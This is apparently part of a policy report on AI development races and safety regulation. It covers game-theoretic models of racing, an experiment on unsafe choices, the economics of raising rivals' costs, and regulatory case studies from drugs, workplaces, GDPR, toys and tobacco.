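In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied whether people in front really do take more care. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did.

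The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the number of times the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

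Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Instead, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time from the second round on. The prediction that people's general willingness to gamble would affect their choices also failed. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a fairly small difference of about a third of a standard deviation from the other groups.

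The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found in the choices of 338 participants was that people responded to their rivals. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70 percent of the time after a rival did.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers excluded first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again rose by about a fifth with each step of lead.

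The rules of the game may explain part of the pattern. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 units at no risk. Some players who fell behind may have chosen Unsafe because they had given up on winning, not because they hoped to catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a disaster hurts everyone.

The experiment did not include a minimum standard, and the researchers warn that their results show associations between choices, not causes. If unsafe conduct does spread between competitors, a minimum might have the extra benefit of removing some of the conduct that rivals respond to.

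### When a leader slows down and its rival catches up

Developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, whereas a real leader can slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research and institutions can cope with AI up to a level of capability called the safety threshold, which rises steadily but more slowly than the capability of a company at full speed. While the more capable company is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

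In a simple example, two companies are level with each other and with the threshold. At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profits by 20 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 10 percent. The threshold rises at half of full speed. Profits therefore grow by 10 percent a year if both companies race, and by 5 percent, with no risk of disaster, if both keep pace with the threshold. If the risk is the same however far the companies are above the threshold, they are better off both racing than both keeping pace when the annual risk is below 5 percent.

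A company that slows down alone faces a different calculation. By moving at half speed, it gives up 10 percentage points of growth a year. If its rival will race whatever happens, slowing down is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10 percent. Let α be the growth in profits from a company's own progress at full speed, β the loss from its rival's, and g the speed of the threshold as a share of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh show that the two boundaries are

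(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

| Annual risk of disaster while racing | What companies that start level can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing, or keeping pace with the threshold |
| Above 10% | Keeping pace with the threshold |

Between the boundaries, the result depends on what each company expects of the other. Both would earn more by keeping pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. A rule that kept both at the threshold might be fairly easy to enforce in this range, because a company would lose by breaking it if it expected its rival to respond by racing. The companies in the model count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. They would slow down more readily if they also cared about harm to others.

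When one company is ahead and the two are not simply racing, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. What the leader does depends on how far its capability is above the threshold. If the distance is small, the leader pauses or keeps pace with the threshold until the follower catches up, and then both keep to the threshold. In some cases, the leader races a little further before it pauses. If safety is far behind capability, the leader would give up so much growth by waiting that it races on and accepts the risk.

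In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can use its lead for safety and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, using the lead for safety means losing it, so the leader has to expect its rival to show restraint in return. In one of their examples, a leader slows down until its rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing. The leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That loss is small, but it is enough to keep a company from slowing down if it expects no restraint from its rival.

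Fudenberg and Koh don't model a minimum standard, but required safety research could make the threshold rise faster. If the threshold went from half to three quarters of full speed, the boundaries in the example would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2.5 and 5 percent. At an annual risk of 6 percent, companies that could have ended up racing before would now keep pace with the threshold, at three quarters of full speed. Companies that were already keeping pace would speed up, as developers do in Gan's model, but safety would keep up with them. The rule is less certain to end a race if the risk starts at zero and grows with the distance above the threshold, because racing can then remain a stable outcome however fast safety improves.

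Restraint of this kind also depends on each company seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh examine a delay between developing a model internally and releasing it. A company could race in secret during the delay and build a lead before its rival could respond. In the example above, if the annual risk is 5.5 percent and companies discount future profits at 15 percent a year, they can sustain restraint only if each sees the other's new capabilities within about a year. At a risk of 7 percent, the delay can be as long as 4.7 years.

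Slow news about a rival is even more dangerous when a company that stops can't start again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that both companies may then race until a disaster occurs, because neither can count on its rival noticing in time that it has stopped. Faster news doesn't always help, though, because a company that only partly trusts its rival may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

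Armstrong and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about information. With two developers, capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster is zero if neither developer knows any capabilities, 56 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. In this example, sharing information reduces the risk only if the developers already know their own capabilities. Developers in this model choose only once, so they can't react to what they learn about a rival's conduct.

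Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies let outside evaluators track their internal progress, so that rivals would learn of it before release. The internal-use summaries that California requires would do less to shorten the delay, because rivals may never see them.

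## When a rule costs rivals more than it costs its supporters

A safety rule that raises every developer's costs can still benefit one of them financially if it raises the others' costs more. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market. Predatory pricing costs the large company more than its smaller rivals and is profitable only if they leave. When a rival's costs rise, it sells less, so the large company can immediately raise its price or take customers, even if the rival survives. Salop and Scheffman's examples include a mandatory product standard, which can shut rivals out at almost no cost to the company that wanted it.

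Oliver Williamson analysed an American coal case in which large mining companies allegedly helped bring about an industry-wide wage rise. The large companies had to pay the higher wages too, but they relied more on machinery, so the rise hurt small mines more.

Raising rivals' costs differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to steer the rules in its favor. A captured regulator might hand out subsidies or stop inspecting anyone, and neither would raise a rival's costs. A company can also gain from a costly rule that an independent legislature passed for good reasons.

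The economist Bruce Yandle described how companies can support a rule for profit while campaigners support it on principle. He called the two groups bootleggers and Baptists, after the supporters of laws against Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and illegal sellers supported them because legal shops had to close.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that prefers private governance to AI safety laws, compares safety advocates to the Baptists who supported bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons, and large developers to the bootleggers who profited from those bans. It accepts that many advocates are sincere, but argues that the resulting rules burden small companies and newcomers just as much as if the industry had lobbied for them directly. In its view, large developers have a motive to support such rules because competition is fierce, with quality-adjusted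 prices of generative AI models down about 80 percent since 2023. R Street does not estimate what safety rules cost large and small developers, though a large developer's gain depends on the difference between those costs.

### A rule that costs the rival more

Suppose two AI companies sell the same service. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs 40 to supply. When a company sells one more unit, it earns the profit on that unit but lowers the price of all its other units by 1. It therefore stops expanding when the number of units it sells equals its profit per unit. Each company sells 20 units at a price of 60, for a total profit of 20 × 20 = 400.

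Suppose a safety rule adds 3 to the incumbent's unit cost and 9 to the rival's, perhaps because the incumbent already has most of the staff and software it needs. The incumbent's profit rises to 441, and the rival's falls to 225. A rule that added 6 to each company's unit cost would leave each with a profit of 324.

| Added to incumbent's unit cost | Added to rival's unit cost | Price | Incumbent earns | Rival earns |
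|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 441 | 225 |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 324 | 324 |
| 3 | 3 | 62 | 361 | 361 |
| 3 | 0 | 61 | 324 | 441 |

The price rises by a third of the combined increase in the two companies' costs. If the incumbent's cost rises by 3 and its rival's by 9, the price rises by 4, which more than covers the incumbent's increase. The price also rises by 4 if both costs rise by 6, but then the incumbent loses. The incumbent gains only if its rival's cost rises by more than twice as much as its own. With four such rivals, each rival's cost needs to rise by only slightly more than 1.25 times as much, because each increase adds to the price.

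In the last row of the table, the rival is exempt. The incumbent bears the whole burden, so the rival now gains and the incumbent loses. The revenue thresholds in the American state laws protect entrants with few sales in the same way.

A rule that benefits an incumbent can still be good for society. The rule that adds 3 to one company's costs and 9 to the other's costs the companies and their customers 286 in total, counting the purchases that customers give up. The rule that adds 6 to both costs them 304, because it moves no sales to a company that can comply more cheaply. Either rule is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) likewise finds that the effect on total welfare can go either way, even before counting any harm that a rule prevents.

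The rival would also lose more from the lopsided rule (175) than the incumbent would gain (41), so a well-organised rival should be willing to spend more on lobbying against the rule than the incumbent spends on lobbying for it. The incumbent's strategy works better against companies that can't lobby. R Street points out that large companies have already paid to organise themselves politically, while entrepreneurs who haven't entered the market yet have much less influence.

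Salop and Scheffman study a large company that faces many small ones. The strategy pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the large company's average cost, assuming that the company keeps its own sales unchanged. From their equations, the price rises by

Δp = Δc / (1 + ε/((1 − σ)η)).

Here Δc is the increase in the small companies' cost of supplying one more unit, and σ is the large company's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy ε percent less and the small companies supply η percent more. If σ is 60 percent, ε is 1 and η is 2, the price rises by 44 percent of Δc, so the large company gains only if the small companies' costs rise by more than 2.25 times as much as its own. If customers can easily switch to something the rule doesn't cover, such as a free model from abroad, ε is very large, so the price hardly moves and the large company gains almost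 nothing.

### Equal costs that remove a rival

Some compliance costs don't depend on sales. A company may need the same legal department and audit whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional research focused on costs that rise with output.

Suppose the rule costs each company 450 a year, however much it sells. This gives neither company a reason to change its output, so if both stay in the market, each earns 400, pays 450 and loses 50. If the rival leaves, the incumbent sells 30 units at a price of 70. It earns 900 before compliance costs and 450 after, which is 50 more than it earned without the rule. The incumbent gains even though the rule costs it as much as it costs the rival.

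The incumbent gains from the rule only if the cost is between 400 and 500. Below 400, both companies stay and both are worse off. Above 500, the incumbent has the market to itself but earns less than the 400 it started with. A large company therefore gains from a fixed cost only if the cost drives a rival out or stops a new one from entering. Critics of safety rules often show that such a cost weighs more heavily on small companies, but that is not enough to show that the large company gains.

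Two identical companies would each prefer that the other left, and the example does not determine which one leaves. The incumbent has the advantage if it can afford losses for longer, or if the rival has not entered yet, because a newcomer that expected to earn 400 and pay 450 would never start. Customers and companies together lose 700 when the rival leaves, so the rule would have to prevent a great deal of harm to be worthwhile. If the law exempted the rival, the incumbent would lose money instead and might have to leave.

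A company that supports a strict standard also has to be confident of surviving it. In an example from *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* (Lutz, 2005), a foreign firm pays 50% more than a domestic firm to produce the same quality, but its product starts out with four times the domestic firm's quality. The domestic government then sets a minimum quality about twice the domestic firm's initial level. The foreign firm leaves the market, even though its product was already about twice as good as the standard required.

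Under the standard, the domestic firm can no longer make money at the cheap end of the market, so it moves to the high end and sells a better product than either firm sold before. Because the domestic firm has lower costs, the foreign firm can't make a profit at any level of quality. The domestic firm's profit rises about 23-fold. But if the foreign firm had been more efficient, the same standard would have driven the domestic firm out.

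### When a standard makes the rival a closer competitor

Companies often sell products of different quality to avoid competing directly. A minimum standard forces the low-quality company to improve its product, which makes the two products closer substitutes. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, shows that the high-quality company then raises its own quality to stay different, even though it already met the standard. The gap still narrows, price competition intensifies, and customers get better products for their money.

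In *Minimum Quality Standards and Equilibrium Selection with Asymmetric Firms*, Bonroy and Constantatos (2005) report Ronnen's finding that a minimum quality standard always reduces the high-quality company's profit. The low-quality company gains from a moderate standard but loses from a stricter one. We can estimate the high-quality company's loss by solving Bonroy and Constantatos's equations for two equally efficient companies. If the better product has a quality of 100, the other company chooses 19. If the law then requires at least 25, the high-quality company raises its quality to 101, but its price falls by about 5 percent and its profit by about 10 percent.

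The low-quality company's profit also falls by about 10 percent in this example. It gains only from standards barely above 19, and the gain is negligible. The companies in the earlier examples choose how much to sell instead of what price to charge. For such markets, Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, report Tommaso Valletti's finding that a minimum quality standard reduces both companies' profits.

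Whether the incumbent gains therefore depends on what the rule makes its rival spend money on. If the rival spends 9 per unit on paperwork, its product becomes more expensive to supply but no better, and the incumbent can take some of its customers. But if it spends the money on something customers value, it becomes a closer competitor.

Customers can rarely judge how safe an AI model is, which weakens Ronnen's effect. The effect would be stronger where business customers pay for reliability or security. A developer that markets itself as more careful than its rivals might also lose some of its appeal if the law required similar care from all of them.

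A developer that a rule would cost less than its rivals may do better by acting before the rule becomes law. In *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998) find that if the high-quality company can commit to a quality level before the regulator sets the standard, the regulator sets a weaker one and society is worse off. A developer that published a voluntary safety framework and then supported a law with roughly the same requirements would fit this pattern, whatever its intentions. R Street describes a related motive, in which companies help to write a law because they expect a more expensive one if they don't.

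### A limit that binds everyone

A company may also want a rule that makes none of its rivals worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. In the model, when there are too many companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

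Suppose two companies could each try to build AGI. The one that builds it gains 100 if all goes well, but there is a one in two chance of a catastrophe in which both lose 300. The builder's expected payoff is 50 − 150 = −100, so a company with no rival would not try. But if its rival is going to build AGI anyway, a company expects to lose 150 by staying out and only 125 by joining the race with an equal chance of winning. Both therefore race, and each would be 125 better off under a law that stopped them both.

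In an article by his university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Bueno de Mesquita concludes that companies may support regulation in some circumstances because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". The model makes this motive plausible but doesn't show that any particular company has it.

In the same model, having fewer racers can reduce risk. If the industry's resources are fixed, dividing them among more companies shifts them from safety to speed. A rule that drove out a rival might therefore make a catastrophe less likely, even if the rule's supporters cared only about profit. A wider lead can have a similar effect by giving the leader more time for safety. For the rule to be worthwhile in the fixed-cost example, the reduction in risk would have to be worth more than the 700 that customers and companies lose.

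Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of companies. With few companies, the extra resources can improve safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A profit-seeking incumbent would ask for the same policy, so a government considering it would need independent evidence that the number of competitors matters as much as the model implies.

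Even a limit that treats all companies equally can raise their profits at their customers' expense. The two companies in the example each sell 20 units and earn 400. If a law limited each to 15 units, the price would rise to 70 and each would earn 450, but safety would not change. A limit on computing power could restrict sales in this way while also reducing risk.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competing companies may deploy AI too early to maximise their joint profit, especially when their technologies are similar. A rule that delayed deployment could then raise all their profits. In other cases, companies wait too long because each hopes to learn from a rival's release.

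### Telling the motives apart

A company that wants to burden its rivals and one that wants relief from the race may both support the same bill. We should expect them to want different details in it, so we can learn more about a company's motives from the amendments it proposes than from its general support.

| Proposed provision | Company that wants to raise rivals' costs | Company that wants relief from the race |
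|---|---|---|
| Public money or free tools to help smaller companies comply | Opposes | Supports |
| Exemption for competitors whose models are too weak to be dangerous | Opposes | Accepts |
| Exemption for a well-funded developer close to the frontier | Opposes | Opposes |
| Duty that costs the supporter more than its rivals | Opposes | Accepts if it makes the race safer |

The clearest test of whether a company supports a rule for the sake of safety is whether it also supports helping its rivals comply. In the first example, if the government paid 6 of the 9 that the rule adds to the rival's unit cost, both companies' costs would rise by 3. This help would reduce the incumbent's earnings from 441 to 361 but leave both companies' precautions unchanged, so the incumbent could hardly oppose it on safety grounds.

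A large developer's stance on exemptions is harder to interpret. It loses almost nothing by supporting an exemption for tiny companies, because they take few of its customers. A rich laboratory with few sales threatens the developer's position and could also cause a catastrophe, so opposing an exemption for it fits either motive. The developer's stance on exempting companies that sell cheaper and much less capable models to the same customers separates the motives, because those companies take sales from it but add little to the risk of catastrophe.

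A company's support for a rule is better evidence that it is concerned about the race when the rule would restrict it more than any of its rivals. For example, a developer that relied heavily on its own unreleased models might support strict limits on internal use, or the most advanced developer might support a limit on advancing further. A desire to raise rivals' costs can't easily explain either position. Supporting a requirement the company already meets proves little, because the rule adds nothing to its own costs and may add a lot to its rivals'.

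One can detect a company that wants to head off stricter regulation by comparing its positions on several bills. Such a company tends to support a weak bill when a strong one looks likely, and to lose interest once the strong one has failed. It may also ask for a clause that stops other governments from going further. A company that instead wants relief from the race needs a rule strong enough to change what its rivals do, so it has no reason to prefer a weak bill that doesn't.

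The reactions of rivals and investors also help show whether a rule favors its supporters. Smaller frontier developers will probably oppose a rule that would shift profits to the leader, but may support one that slows everyone. If a bill passes unexpectedly and the supporter's shares rise while its rivals' shares fall, investors probably expect the supporter to take customers from its rivals. If all the companies' shares rise, investors may expect a safer race or higher prices for customers.

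None of these tests is conclusive. A company risks little by publicly supporting a provision it expects to fail, and its lobbyists may say something different in private. Its managers may also disagree, or want both the safety and the profit.

Comparing a company's profit before and after a rule can mislead. In Bonroy and Constantatos's model, a standard can lead a slightly less efficient domestic firm to take over the high-quality end of the market from a foreign rival. The firm would then earn more if the government removed the standard and the firm kept its new position, so the standard appears to hurt it. But without the standard, the firm would probably never have gained that position.

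### Why American law protects this lobbying

A company that deliberately shuts out its competitors can break American antitrust law, but one that asks the government to shut them out generally doesn't. Lawyers call this the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) concerned the railways' campaign for laws that would hurt long-distance truckers. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) was the coal case that Williamson analysed. Large mining companies and the miners' union had allegedly also pressed the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies that sold coal to a federal power producer. The Court held that antitrust law applies to business conduct and not to political activity. It reasoned that officials need information from the people a law affects, and that the Constitution protects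 the right to petition the government. Lobbying is protected even when its purpose is to destroy a competitor.

The antitrust protection for lobbying doesn't cover a sham, such as a series of baseless objections that a company files only to delay a rival's licence. It also doesn't automatically extend to private standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a private association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to protect them, although many state and local governments routinely adopted the code as law. AI developers can therefore lobby Congress together for a strict safety law with little antitrust risk, but they could face a lawsuit if they used an industry body's safety standard to exclude a competitor. Courts will rarely examine the developers'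 motives for lobbying, so legislators have to judge for themselves whether the rule is worth the cost.

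## Established firms and safety rules in other industries

AI safety laws are too new for anyone to know which companies gain from them. Governments have regulated medicines, factories, personal data, toys and cigarettes for longer. In each case, we can ask whether the rule cost small companies and newcomers more than established ones, and whether the established companies supported it. These questions are separate because a large company can gain from a rule it fought, or support one that doesn't harm its rivals. Either way, the rule may also have protected the public.

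### Drug approval after 1962

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe before they sell it. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Companies then also had to prove that a medicine works, which takes expensive clinical trials. A trial costs about the same for a large company as for a small one.

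Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how FDA rules changed research productivity, roughly what a company gets for the money it spends on research. Thomas compared American companies with different research budgets and used British productivity trends as a control, to separate the FDA's effect from other factors that made new drugs harder to find. Smaller companies suffered productivity losses that Thomas calls "devastating". The largest lost only a little productivity and apparently gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales by more than enough to offset the loss. Britain also tightened its drug controls after thalidomide, so the comparison would understate the FDA's effect.

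The large companies had not asked for this advantage. The industry opposed much of the bill, whose original version would also have weakened drug patents.

A regulator can favour established companies without meaning to. An official who has reviewed ten applications from one company knows how far to trust its data, and may approve the eleventh quickly. The same official, applying the same standard, needs more time to be equally sure about a newcomer.

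Thomas measured productivity and sales, not patients' health. One clear public benefit of the 1962 law was the FDA's review of about 3,400 products that companies had put on sale under the old law. By 1984, the agency had found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. The harm to patients is harder to measure, because it comes from the lack of drugs that small companies never developed.

### Workplace and environmental rules

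In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1987) examined how two American agencies, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), affected wages and profits. They separated a company's own compliance costs from its gain when a rule raises its rivals' costs. Rivals may pay more because a small factory needs the same equipment as a large one, or because inspectors visit some kinds of company more often. They concluded that the rules tended to favour large firms and the older industrial regions of the north, at the expense of small firms and the south.

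Wages belong in the study because workers can share in a company's gains. Labour unions campaigned for the 1970 law that created OSHA, while most employers' groups opposed a strong law. So a large employer that later profited from the rules may not have lobbied for them.

The evidence that OSHA made work safer is thin. *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries* (Bartel and Thomas, 1982) found that more inspections increased companies' compliance and so reduced injuries. The effect was statistically significant but small. The estimate implies that doubling inspections would cut the rate of working days lost to injury by about 3 percent. *The Impact of OSHA and EPA Regulation on Productivity* (Gray, 1986) found no significant reduction in injury rates.

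Gray also found that both agencies concentrate on industries with poor records. Dangerous industries therefore have many inspections as well as many injuries, which can hide a benefit from the inspections. A study of inspections also misses any precaution that a company took simply because the rule existed.

Some environmental rules had much larger benefits. The number of American children aged one to five with elevated levels of lead in their blood fell from about 13.5 million in 1978 to about 250,000 in 2007–08, according to *Testimony of Anne M. Northup* (2011). Northup attributes this mostly to the removal of lead from gasoline, which the EPA oversaw, and to work on lead paint. The EPA therefore did a great deal for public health, even though its rules favoured large firms.

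### Data protection in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with personal data. It affects most websites because they rely on outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or supply videos, and these vendors receive data about the visitors. A website that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

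In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how websites' use of outside vendors changed when the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). During 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and logged the vendors their browser contacted. Within a week of the start of enforcement on 25 May, websites had cut their use of vendors by 15 percent, and they were more likely to keep the large ones. The vendor market became 17 percent more concentrated, mainly because the shares of Google and Facebook grew.

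| Change from before the GDPR | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Small vendors lost business because of their customers' decisions. A website owner who can be fined for sharing data may feel safer with a well-known vendor, even if a small one complies just as well. Johnson and colleagues also suggest that large vendors may offer better products. They did not observe prices, so it is unclear whether website owners paid more.

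Fewer vendors meant that fewer companies received visitors' data, which was the purpose of the law. But most of that benefit disappeared within seven months. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. The exception was advertising, where websites still used fewer vendors at the end of the year and large vendors still had a bigger share.

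The law may have had a lasting effect even though vendor use returned to earlier levels, because use had been growing for years and might have kept growing without the law. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to measure this, so they put most weight on the first week.

American technology companies lobbied to weaken the GDPR while the EU was writing it, and neither Google nor Facebook campaigned for it. In 2019, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for other countries to adopt similar rules, but by then Facebook had already paid to comply.

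### Toys, and a large company's own laboratories

Toy makers, by contrast, asked for regulation. In 2007, several dozen companies recalled toys, many because of lead paint. Mattel, the largest American toy maker, issued six of the recalls, covering more than 2 million toys. That September, the consumer group Consumers Union told a U.S. Senate hearing that it welcomed the Toy Industry Association's support for mandatory federal testing.

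The companies disagreed about who should do the tests. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the head of the retailer Toys R Us favoured independent third parties. Mattel's chief executive, Robert Eckert, told senators that his company would use its own laboratories or ones it had certified, according to *Mattel CEO Vows Safer Toys*.

Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in August 2008. It set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, and required third-party tests of products for children aged 12 and under. But a manufacturer could use its own laboratory if a "firewall" protected the results from pressure by management. Claims Journal's *Large Toy Maker Mattel Exempt from U.S. Third-Party Safety Test* (2009) reports that Mattel pushed hard for this exception and spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2008.

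The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can approve such a laboratory only if it finds that the laboratory protects consumers at least as well as an independent one would. The laboratory must tell the CPSC immediately if anyone tries to influence a result, and employees must be able to report pressure confidentially. In July 2009, *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Ewell, 2009) presented the commissioners with seven applications, all from laboratories that Mattel owned. A committee of four senior staff members had compared training records, manuals and organisation charts with the legal criteria. It unanimously recommended all seven laboratories, but refused two of them permission to carry out one type of test each. The commissioners approved Mattel's request 3–0.

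The exception was open to other companies. In 2010, the CPSC recognised four more laboratories, two of which did not belong to Mattel. But a company needed its own laboratory to apply, so small toy makers had to pay outside laboratories. Mattel had run its own for about 25 years, according to California Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs*.

Northup, a commissioner who opposed the testing rules, cites a CPSC estimate that testing one toy could cost between $3,712 and $7,348. Larger companies can usually spread that cost over many more sales, so testing adds much less to their cost per toy sold.

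| Toys sold of one design | Testing cost per toy, low estimate | Testing cost per toy, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $7.42 | $14.70 |
| 7,500 | $0.49 | $0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | less than 1 cent | less than 1 cent |

A new colour or accessory can require new tests, so a workshop that makes many designs in small numbers pays for testing repeatedly. A board member of the Handmade Toy Alliance, which had 592 member businesses, told senators that the law could close her business because she couldn't afford the tests, although her products were safe. Large companies paid too. Northup reports that one furniture maker spent about $13 million on a system for testing, tracking and labelling, and found no component above the lead limit.

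Supporters of the law accepted that it hurt small companies. Adler (2011), in *Supplemental Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, agreed with the CPSC's finding of a "significant impact on a substantial number of small entities", though he complained that claims of price increases of up to 50 percent were unsourced. In August 2011, Congress told the CPSC to look for cheaper alternatives for companies with sales below $1 million a year that make fewer than 7,500 units of a product. The CPSC also let suppliers test a component once for all the toy makers that buy it.

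Nobody settled whether the law made children safer. Mattel had no lead recalls between 2007 and September 2009, but it had promised stricter testing before the law passed, and the CPSC had postponed some of the required tests. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2018), the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics called the lead limits an important step, because no level of lead is safe for children. Northup had argued earlier that most of the fall in children's blood lead came before the law and that the CPSC had never done a full cost-benefit analysis of its rules under it. Both can be right, since the limits may have removed a real hazard even if many of the tests were done on products that were already harmless.

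Mattel could have asked for an exception from outside testing to make its toys safer, or to save money while its rivals paid for outside tests. A company that wanted safer toys would want testers close to the production line, and Mattel said its arrangement let it test more than any competitor. Mattel's position on relief for small toy makers would be better evidence of its motive.

Mattel's record gives some reason for caution. Consumers Union told the Senate that the company had paid $1.1 million in 2001 for failing to promptly report a fire hazard in its ride-on cars, and $975,000 in 2007 over loose screws that small children could swallow or inhale. Mattel had known about the screws for months and collected 32 reports before it told the CPSC, though it denied wrongdoing.

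### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and sold about half of all American cigarettes, supported the 2009 law that let the FDA regulate tobacco. Leading public-health groups also supported it. Philip Morris's main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

The law gave Philip Morris, the market leader, two advantages. It restricted advertising, which smaller brands need more than well-known ones. Johnson and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found advertising limits had made the cigarette market more concentrated. The law also required FDA permission for new products, while products already on the market in February 2007 could stay. Reynolds and Lorillard sued within months to overturn the marketing restrictions. Philip Morris did not join them, as one would expect if the restrictions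 favoured the leader.

The law burdened Philip Morris too. It paid the most toward the FDA's tobacco work, because cigarette makers pay in proportion to their market shares, and it stood to lose sales if fewer people smoked. A leader can accept a smaller market if its share grows enough. If the law shrank the market by 10 percent, a company that had held half of it would need about 56 percent of the smaller market to sell as many cigarettes as before. The law also forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes or require the removal of all nicotine, which protected every cigarette maker from the strictest possible regulation.

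It is hard to tell how much the 2009 tobacco law itself changed. A few companies already dominated the cigarette market, and Reynolds's purchase of Lorillard in 2015 concentrated it further, independently of the law. Smoking fell after 2009, but it had been falling for decades. Congress had also just raised the federal tax on a pack from 39 cents to $1.01, which discourages smoking regardless of FDA regulation.

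Of these cases, tobacco has the strongest evidence that a market leader backed a rule partly because of its effect on competitors. It is also the case where the product of the leader, Philip Morris, was the hazard, so the public could benefit from the rule even if the company's motives were entirely commercial.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers face testing costs that don't depend on sales. Suppose a required evaluation costs $5 million. That adds 1 percent to the cost of a model that cost $500 million to train, and 50 percent to one that cost $10 million. The revenue thresholds in the American state laws avoid most of this problem. A law that required the same evaluation of every model would burden small developers disproportionately, as testing rules did small toy makers.

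Established developers would also benefit from regulators' familiarity with them. A regulator that had already assessed four models from one company could probably assess its fifth faster than a newcomer's first. A few weeks' delay, which might cost a toy maker some Christmas sales, could decide which AI developer wins the race. Business customers might also choose a well-known developer to reduce their own legal risk, as websites did under the GDPR.

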